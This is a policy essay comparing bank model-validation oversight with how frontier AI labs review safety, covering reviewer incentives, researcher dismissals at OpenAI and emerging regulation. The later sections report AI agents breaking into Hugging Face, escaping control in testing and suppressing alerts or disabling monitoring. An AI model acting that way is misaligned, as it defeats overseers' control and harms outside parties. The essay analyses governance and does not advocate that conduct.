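A more dramatic comparison has circulated since the spring, claiming that over 20,000 people are building advanced AI and fewer than 200 are working on its safety. Tom's Guide's *I cover AI for a living* takes it from the documentary *The AI Doc*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The AI Doc* (2026), a long guide to the film from a nonprofit that wants a ban on frontier development, does not repeat the figure or give a source for it. Nobody can check the count without knowing what was included as safety work, and the 2025 post found three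 times as many technical safety staff, so the film's figure is best not used.

### Too few people to review each other

Suppose a lab has 40 technical safety staff spread evenly over five subjects. Eight of them work on biological weapons, and five of those eight built the filters or designed the tests. That leaves three who could judge the filters independently. If one is on leave and another is preparing tests for the next model, only one person is left to review the work, with no one to check their conclusions.

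Reviewers in a small team are also likely to judge safeguards that they or their closest colleagues built. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI listed its dangerous-capability testing and its oversight and control work under teams that answer to the same two leaders. Someone who finds that a control doesn't work may therefore have to report a teammate's failure to the executive responsible for both of them. Anthropic listed its safeguards team separately from its frontier red team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, so a lab can keep the roles apart if it has enough people. Some bank validators work in small teams too, but a bank can hire a consulting firm that tests the same kind of model for dozens of other banks.

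A validator who reviews the same developers for years may come to trust them too much, and rotation is a common remedy. OpenAI rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews its safety reports, every year to balance continuity with fresh perspectives, a spokesperson told Obsolete for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The rotation applies only to the committee's leadership.

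OpenAI has had a lot of unplanned turnover. In July 2024, it moved Aleksander Mądry out of his job as head of Preparedness, the team that studied catastrophic risks. By the following April, his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post, and OpenAI had spread the team's work across several other teams. With each change like this, a small team loses knowledge that only one person may have had.

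### A validator's bonus and a reviewer's shares

Banks try to ensure that a validator loses nothing by finding a fault. In its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of regulators, wrote that firms should pay risk-control staff independently of the business areas they oversee, so that a trading desk's profits don't decide the bonus of the person who checks its models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance also recommended rewarding validators for criticism, though the 2026 text dropped this. The separate reporting line protects a validator's career, because the head of trading neither writes the validator's appraisal nor controls promotions. At large US banks, the chief risk officer reports to a committee of the board as well as to the chief executive, so a serious objection can reach the board without going through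 the managers who want the model.

Bank validators may own shares in their bank, but a single mortgage model hardly affects the share price. Frontier labs pay many of their staff partly in equity, and a lab's value depends on a handful of models, so a reviewer who holds equity has a financial stake in the release under review.

In an example with assumed figures, a reviewer holds $5 million in a lab's equity and finds a problem. Reporting it would delay a release and cut the company's valuation by 2%, which would cost her $100,000 on paper. If she says nothing, she loses money only if the problem leads to a disaster that makes her shares worthless, so her expected loss is $5 million multiplied by the probability of that disaster. The two losses are equal when that probability is 2%. If she cared only about money, she would report a flaw with a 5% chance of destroying the company, because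 silence would cost her $250,000 on average, but she would keep quiet about one with a 1% chance, because silence would cost her $50,000.

Equity therefore gives her a reason to care about large risks to the company, but not about smaller ones, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe. That chance is far too high for everyone outside the company, who would bear most of the harm and own none of the shares. Her finding would also cost her colleagues, whom she sees every day, $400 million if the staff together hold $20 billion of equity.

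The assumed 2% could easily be wrong. Investors might ignore a short delay, or punish it severely if a rival released first. There is no documented case of a lab reviewer softening a finding to protect her shares, though such a case would be hard to detect. The clearest evidence that equity and criticism conflict concerns people who were leaving. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company. The Future of Life Institute also faulted Meta in 2026 for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism.

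### Why employers hire people who care

A reviewer's commitment to the mission might counteract bad financial incentives. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models how such commitment affects pay and effort. A worker chooses effort e, which is also the probability that a project succeeds, and effort costs the worker e²/2. The employer gains π from a success and pays a bonus b for it. The worker also gets private satisfaction θ from success, which is larger when the employer's mission is closer to the worker's own.

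The worker's expected gain is e(b + θ) − e²/2, so they choose e = b + θ. The employer's expected gain is (b + θ)(π − b), which is largest at b = (π − θ)/2 as long as θ is smaller than π and the worker has no better offer elsewhere. If π is 0.8, a worker with no interest in the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker with θ = 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time, so the employer gets more effort for a smaller bonus.

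Safety review is close to the case in which b is zero. A lab can't sensibly pay a bonus for each year without a catastrophe, because a careless reviewer would collect it almost as often as a good one. The formula then reduces to e = θ, so the reviewer's effort depends entirely on how much she cares. This is a good reason for a lab to staff its safety teams with people who believe in the mission.

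Mission motivation is also a weakness, because θ measures the fit between a person and an employer. If the company's priorities change, θ falls even though the reviewer has not changed. In the example, a fall from 0.4 to zero cuts the success rate from 60% to 40% even after the employer doubles the bonus. Without a bonus, effort drops to zero. Besley and Ghatak add that a close match can make an organisation conservative, since people who joined for one mission resist a new one.

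In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007), Canice Prendergast considers officials who investigate cases and whom the employer can't easily pay by results. Someone who cares only mildly about getting the answer right won't investigate much. Prendergast concludes that the employer should often choose biased officials, who look harder because they care more, and accept that some of their decisions will be skewed. The useful direction of the bias depends on the job. On this logic, a teacher should care about pupils more than the school does, while a tax inspector should be a little hostile to taxpayers.

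A safety reviewer's job is like an inspector's, because the people asking for approval nearly always want a yes. A lab should therefore prefer reviewers who are more suspicious of a model than the lab's chief executive is. Bank regulators ask for "objective" critics, but in 2011 they also recommended rewarding validators for being critical, and they left others to decide how to respond to the criticism. A somewhat hostile reviewer fits that arrangement well enough.

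Prendergast also warns that self-selection won't reliably supply the right people. A job with discretion attracts both the people the employer most wants and the people it least wants, because both groups care about controlling the decision. At a lab, applicants could include people who want to stop dangerous models and people who want to approve the new model themselves so that it comes out quickly. The executives who choose between them usually want the model released.

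### Staff who resigned

Several departures fit the view that committed reviewers are hard to secure with money. Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to Transformer. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, replied that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model and would accept release delays if it hadn't yet met its safety bar.

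Kokotajlo said he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly when AI reached human level. Both cases match Besley and Ghatak's account of a mission that has drifted away from the people hired for it. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI, but not all left in protest. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two, and several gave no public reason.

Two more resignations followed in September 2026. David Robinson of OpenAI's Safety Systems team quit and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says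 Coxon was reacting partly to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then endorsed the idea of "pacing" frontier research. Coxon may have helped persuade them, but so may the attack and the petition with 1,386 signatures.

Resigning is a poor way to challenge a model, though. It gets attention once and leaves the lab with one fewer critic. After Leike left, OpenAI closed his team and spread its work across the company. In 2011, bank regulators judged influence by whether validation led to changes, and by that test a resignation usually means earlier objections failed.

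### Staff who stayed

Commitment can also lead a reviewer to approve a risk. Suppose a reviewer with no equity in her lab estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe if the lab stays ahead and a 15% chance if a less careful rival takes the lead (the numbers are invented). She finds a flaw that raises the first estimate to 12%. Fixing it would take three months, and she expects the rival to pull ahead in that time. She approves the release out of concern for safety, because 12% is less than 15%, and changing her pay would not change her decision.

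A bank validator can't defend a flawed model by saying that rivals' models are worse, since another bank's bad mortgage formula doesn't make this one any sounder. Anthropic uses a company-level version of that argument to explain why it won't commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone. The argument may be correct, but it depends on a guess about rivals, and a reviewer who likes her colleagues and believes in her employer will tend to guess that the rivals are worse. Obsolete describes Anthropic as the work of an earlier wave of safety staff who left OpenAI. Their commitment to safety led them to found another frontier lab.

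Some of the people who stayed have been frank about the risk. While still at OpenAI, the safety researcher Mikita Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The 1,386 signers asked the US government to slow the industry down, and most presumably stayed in their jobs. They may think their presence reduces the danger, and people who think so can still review a model strictly. But since alarmed people do stay, a reviewer's private alarm is a poor predictor of whether she will object to a particular release.

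OpenAI's staff showed how far loyalty to a lab can go in November 2023, when the board removed Altman and about 95% of them signed a letter demanding his return. Transformer noted that four of the eight safety-minded employees who later left, including Leike and Kokotajlo, had apparently not signed. Safety staff seem to have resisted the pull of that loyalty better than most, but because these four went on to leave, they were probably not typical of their colleagues.

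### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the attack. The two sides agree on some of the events but disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. OpenAI dismissed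 all three a week later.

Balesni and Korbak both say OpenAI tied their dismissals to their contact with outside organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

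Wang, by contrast, says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had the access from earlier work, had asked the company nearly a year before to remove it, and reported the incident immediately after opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters.

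OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and that it agreed with the letter's requests to keep models monitorable and to continue working with outside assessors. It told the US broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason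 for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

No outsider has published a check of either account. OpenAI's account is not implausible, and a bank would have taken the messages seriously too. In September 2022 US regulators fined large banks and brokers a total of about $1.8 billion because employees had discussed business on private apps without keeping records. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

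OpenAI's critics often cite a precedent. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had previously worked there, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. That makes five current or former safety researchers dismissed in two and a half years. It is hard to say whether this is a pattern without knowing how many other employees OpenAI dismissed for leaks in that time.

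For the remaining reviewers, the motive for the dismissals matters less than what they can learn from the case. With a written rule, they could avoid just the conduct it forbids. If they know only that two colleagues who dealt with outside evaluators lost their jobs, their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organisations. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns, though this is second-hand evidence from an interested party. thezvi observes that current staff have said nothing publicly, which could reflect fear, agreement with the company or sensible legal caution.

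Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Their letter also repeats a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is right, the staff's commitment worked as one would hope, because they saw the weakness and reported it, but the company carried on.

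### One small community

The same events show how well the people who check frontier AI know each other. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal against more opaque models, and Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, then wrote a similar one with others. After Greenblatt publicly called for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR contracted him to help carry it out, and has since hired him.

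None of this is improper, and it is hard to avoid in a field of perhaps a thousand specialists. But people who read the same papers tend to look for the same faults. If each reviewer catches 70% of the flaws in a safety assessment, and their misses are independent, two reviewers together catch 91%. If their shared training instead leads all of them to miss the same 20% of flaws, while each still catches 70% overall and their other misses are independent, two reviewers catch about 79% and ten catch 80%. Hiring more people from the same community would fix the shortage described earlier but would not help catch that 20%.

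Monitoring the chain of thought is a plausible candidate for a shared assumption, because many of the field's leading people have staked so much on it. But the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index questioned both this method and research into models' inner workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The panel included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, both known for warning about catastrophic AI risk, so the wider community can criticise its own favourite methods.

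The labs hire from only part of that community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that no amount of safety testing would solve the central problem of getting a superhuman system to want what people want. Someone who believes this is unlikely to apply for a job deciding whether the next model is safe enough to release. Someone who thinks the catastrophic risks are far-fetched has little reason to apply either. The labs' reviewers mostly believe that the danger is serious and that the labs' approach to it is workable, and they have few colleagues who would dispute either belief.

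## What bank examiners check and who checks the labs

Bank validators can also all miss the same problem, or give way to the managers whose model they are reviewing. Supervisors send in examiners partly to catch such failures. These officials inspect a bank's records and practices and can require changes, and at the largest US banks a team of them works on site all year. Frontier labs have no examiners, although several governments have recently gained some of the powers an examiner would need.

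### How an examination worked

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet in the agency's handbook for examiners, is the fullest public description of the examiner's job. It turned the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, into a list of things for examiners to do at a bank.

Examiners first read the notes from the last examination, audit reports with management's replies, the list of unresolved problems, the bank's policies, and the minutes of board and committee meetings. They asked managers what had changed since the last examination and then chose which procedures to carry out, because the OCC seldom expected them to need every one. They could also call on the OCC's economists.

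Next, examiners checked a sample of model documentation to see whether someone unfamiliar with the model could work out how it operated, what it assumed and where it stopped being reliable. They also checked a sample of validation reports to see whether the validators had covered conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes, and had explained the model's main limitations in terms a manager could follow. Examiners mostly judged the bank's validation rather than validating the models again themselves, so a small team could cover a bank with hundreds of models.

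Examiners also checked whether banks fixed the problems that validators found. Suppose a validator had reported that a mortgage formula underestimated defaults among self-employed borrowers. The examiner would look for that finding in the bank's tracking records, then for management's written response, then for evidence that the bank had made the change and that senior managers and the board had reviewed it. If the finding had been open for two years, or if someone had closed it without changing the formula, the validators probably lacked influence.

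Under the OCC's procedures, examiners considered whether the bank prohibited the use of models with significant unresolved problems, whether its control staff had authority to restrict a model, and whether those staff told the board when they disagreed with a business unit about a risk. They also looked at whether validators' pay depended on how critical and unbiased their reviews were. These checks come close to covering whether validators had ever stopped a model, but none of the procedures explicitly told examiners to ask that. A bank could satisfy some of the checks with a well-written policy, so a good examiner would have asked for an example.

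The booklet ends with a long questionnaire. One question is whether reports to managers count the models with overdue validations, the models in use without validation, and those running on a temporary exemption. Each question has spaces for yes or no, comments, and "document references". The third space matters most here because it led examiners to look for a document supporting each yes.

At the end of an examination, examiners rated the bank's model risk management as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak and discussed the result with its managers. If they found a deficient practice, they could write it up as a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank had to correct it. Examiners then checked whether the bank had corrected the practice, and a bank that ignored the notice risked an enforcement order. Examination findings are confidential, so the public normally saw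 none of this. Federal law also lets a bank show its supervisor a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else. A bank could therefore be more candid with its examiners than with a court or a newspaper.

### Why a bank might write its disagreements down

A manager who overrules a validator would usually prefer to leave no record, because if the model later fails, a written objection proves that the manager was warned. The bank has a reason to keep the record anyway, because examiners treat a missing one as a fault in itself and a sign that nobody looked. A file with an objection, a reply and a decision looks to them like effective challenge. The record also helps validators, since a manager will find it harder to dismiss an objection that has to be answered in writing.

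Examiners can enforce the habit of keeping validators' objections on file by sampling. Suppose a bank has 400 models and the objections are missing from 40 of the files. An examiner who picks 20 files at random has about an 88% chance of drawing at least one of those. If only one file is bad, the chance is 5%. Examiners improve these odds by deliberately choosing riskier models, but this helps only if they know which models are risky. So examination should be reasonably good at catching a bank that routinely buries dissent, but poor at catching a single bad approval.

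Banks can also write records to satisfy examiners. Validators might document many small objections, all resolved, and settle the serious ones in conversation. The OCC raised a related concern, noting that developers and validators have similar skills and tend to consult each other informally, which can erode the separation between them.

### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

The best-documented test came less than a year after SR 11-7. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely certain companies are to default. Other traders called the man placing the trades the "London Whale" because his positions were large enough to move the market.

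In January 2012, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised its limit while the office finished a new model designed by one of its analysts. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the office, had to approve the model.

JPMorgan's management task force described that review in a January 2013 report. The reviewers noticed that the model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, which staff filled in by manually copying and pasting data. They approved it at the end of January 2012 on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did. They asked for only limited backtesting and did too little to compare the new model's results with the old one's. The task force also found that the office had pressed for a quick decision, which may have made the reviewers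 more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

The new model cut the office's reported value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million overnight, which put it back under its limit.

A spreadsheet error contributed to the fall. To measure how much a rate had moved, the analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum is twice the average, so every movement came out at half its real size, and value-at-risk rises and falls with the size of these movements. The task force thought the error had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The error may not explain the whole fall, since the bank had also changed the method.

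SR 11-7 already recommended testing an adjusted model's forecasts alongside the original's. Anyone who had run both models on the same positions and asked why one result was half the other would have had a good chance of finding the error, which wasn't a subtle one of financial theory.

The bank found the problem that spring, after newspapers had reported on the trades and the losses were growing. On 10 May it went back to the old model, corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million, and disclosed a loss of about $2 billion. The losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

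### What the supervisor missed

The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that Senate investigators criticised the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly. They also accused the bank of trying to hide the losses from its regulators. The bank's trading office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, but the bank did send the OCC reports that showed hundreds of these breaches. OCC officials told the Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier.

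*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) describes an earlier chance, in December 2010, when examiners issued a matter requiring attention that told the office to document its investment decisions. The head of the office objected strongly, saying that senior management already knew what the office was doing, and the OCC did not follow up effectively. A powerful manager had therefore put off an examiner who asked for roughly the record that, according to the argument, examination produces.

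The OCC did far better once it knew where to look. In January 2013, its enforcement order found JPMorgan's model risk management inadequate, among other failings. That September, US and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million, including $300 million from the OCC. Investigators could work out who had approved the model, what the reviewers had noticed and who had pressed them to hurry from the bank's emails, approval papers and limit reports.

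The case supports the claim that a supervised bank keeps a usable record, though banks keep emails for other legal reasons too. It also suggests that keeping a record isn't enough to make managers behave. The review group's doubt about the spreadsheets was on file but changed nothing, and the reports sent to the supervisor included the breaches. Managers have little reason to fear such reports if they see that the supervisor doesn't react to them.

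One disaster is a poor sample. A model that a bank quietly fixes because an examination is coming doesn't become the subject of a Senate report, so the public evidence makes examination look worse than it is. The confidentiality that helps banks to be candid also makes it very hard to tell how much worse.

### What remains of the incentive

When the OCC (2026) withdrew SR 11-7 in April, it also withdrew the examiners' booklet. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two other withdrawn documents, guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Departing from the replacement, SR 26-2, is not in itself grounds for criticism, so an examiner who finds no record of dissent in a file can no longer object for that reason alone.

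In October 2025, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had already proposed limiting matters requiring attention mainly to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. Under that standard, a missing memo would rarely qualify until the model had failed badly, when the memo would mainly be useful to investigators.

Banks still have some reasons to keep the record. The withdrawn booklet noted that binding capital rules, separate from the guidance, require certain banks to review and validate the models they use to calculate capital. These include trading models like JPMorgan's. Internal auditors still check validation, and banks have trained staff and built tracking systems that they are unlikely to scrap at once. A slow decline, beginning with models that no binding rule covers, seems more likely than a sudden collapse.

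### Who could read a lab's internal record

For a lab, the equivalent record would include staff feedback on a Risk Report, safety committee minutes, and emails warning that a test environment isn't secure. The table shows who could see such material as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Stage | Access to internal disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can ask for it |
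| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Company directors, through a staff reporting channel; officials, if a whistleblower comes forward |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Proposed in 2025 | Would depend on private certifiers and auditors |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No routine access |
| SB 315, Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditor has to examine |
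| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Possibly an outside auditor, but no official |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) probe | Under way | FTC staff can demand it |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed 16 November 2026 | State lawyers can seek it as evidence |
| Anthropic's procedural review | About once a year | An outside firm can check that the company collected it |

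### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest thing AI labs have to a bank supervisor. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A lab with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

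Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how the Commission can investigate a company under the AI Act. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the company to produce documents and any other information needed to show that it is complying. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also fine the company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Neither article gives officials the right to enter a lab and search its files, so they need to know what to ask for.

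The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a German-language wire report from October.

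Of these instruments, the Commission's Code of Practice comes closest to effective challenge. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to let staff challenge decisions about the most serious risks, and to give the people who assess those risks enough independence to judge them without bias. They must also make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company's risk management is adequate. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

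Signatories to the Code send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, but the Code does not require them to include objections from their own staff. The Office could still ask for them, since it can hardly judge whether staff are free to challenge decisions without seeing a few cases in which someone did. The topics reported so far concern what the companies have done, and there is no public sign that the Office has asked who disagreed. Staff can also contact the Office directly through a new whistleblower tool.

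### State laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Officials who read these summaries see the company's conclusions but not the internal debate that led to them.

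SB 53 does more for dissent inside the company. A large developer has to run an anonymous channel through which safety staff can report a danger, give the person who reported it monthly updates, and pass the reports to its directors every quarter. The law also protects safety staff who take certain serious concerns to the state attorney general. But a formal report is a drastic step. A reviewer who thinks a biology test was somewhat too easy will say so in a meeting or a comment on a draft, and the law doesn't require anyone to keep a record of it. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them before passing it.

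Two other Californian bills of 2025 involved private reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A certifier could insist on reading internal objections, but developers would choose among competing certifiers and would have a reason to prefer one that asked for less.

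New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, relies mostly on published frameworks and incident reports. But lawmakers put the new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's staff know how to follow a finding through until it is fixed, and the AI office may adopt their method, though the Act doesn't require it to.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which introduces audits in 2028. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety framework will need to see some internal review documents, and may find objections in them. The audit standard will determine whether the auditor then looks for the company's answer, so it will matter more than the audit requirement itself.

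### Federal measures

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, much like the arrangements at a bank, but nobody can enforce it. If a company gave its auditor a narrow brief or ignored the auditor's findings, no official could issue it a matter requiring attention, as a bank examiner could.

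The FTC can demand internal documents, but its purpose differs from that of bank examiners. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of the FTC's work concerns companies that mislead the public, so its staff would want evidence such as an email in which a reviewer disputes a safety claim that the company later published. But they would use it to build a case, and the FTC could close the investigation without publishing anything. Labs would then learn little about what good internal challenge looks like.

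### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents into other companies' systems. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms a whole community. The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

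The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. No court has ruled on the claims.

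The suit is partly about OpenAI's internal culture. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To prove that, his lawyers are likely to ask for internal messages showing who warned whom. If the case gets that far, they may read more of a lab's internal disagreements than any regulator has.

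The financial penalty could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misled customer separately, which would make the total far larger. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its practices could come closest to what a bank examiner does, if it let someone check afterwards that OpenAI had made the changes.

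California already had some influence over OpenAI's internal review. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report. An official who regularly read that committee's minutes would be doing much of an examiner's job. The lawsuit, like the OCC's order against JPMorgan, came after the damage was done.

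Lawsuits can also discourage people from creating the written records that lawsuits depend on. A bank's validator writes for a supervisor who keeps the file confidential. If a lab reviewer writes "this sandbox will not hold", the state of California may later use it as evidence in court. Knowing this, the company's lawyers might advise staff to raise such concerns by phone. They might equally advise managers to answer every warning in writing, because an ignored warning looks worst in court. Which advice labs follow probably depends on whether they expect someone to inspect their records even when nothing has gone wrong.

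### Anthropic's yearly procedural review

The outside firm that reviews Anthropic each year checks whether the company followed the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It doesn't judge substance, such as whether a risk assessment was right.

A reviewer can still confirm from dated internal documents that Anthropic collected staff feedback on each Risk Report and passed it on as the policy requires. This check is useful because a company under pressure to release a model could easily skip a step. It is also more than most of the laws above provide.

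Suppose a staff member had commented that a test for hidden abilities was too weak, and the chief executive had approved the report without changing it or replying. The company would still have followed every step, so the outside firm could report full compliance. An OCC examiner working from the 2021 booklet would have looked for management's response to the comment and for evidence that someone had acted on it.

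## Outside evaluators working inside the labs

A firm that visits Anthropic once a year can check which steps the company took, but it will seldom hear what staff argued about. Examiners at the largest US banks are more likely to hear such arguments because they work in the building all year. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work inside their companies too. These embedded evaluators get some of the access an employee has, and they are the closest thing the labs have to examiners. Anthropic itself compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in the biggest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

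### From the September pledge to the first contracts

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, and OpenAI said soon afterwards that assessors should have "editorial independence".

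Evaluators had a technical reason to want this. Until then they had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Test results are also weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the test settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

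The companies were slower to give up control than these promises suggested. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The talks covered having lab employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

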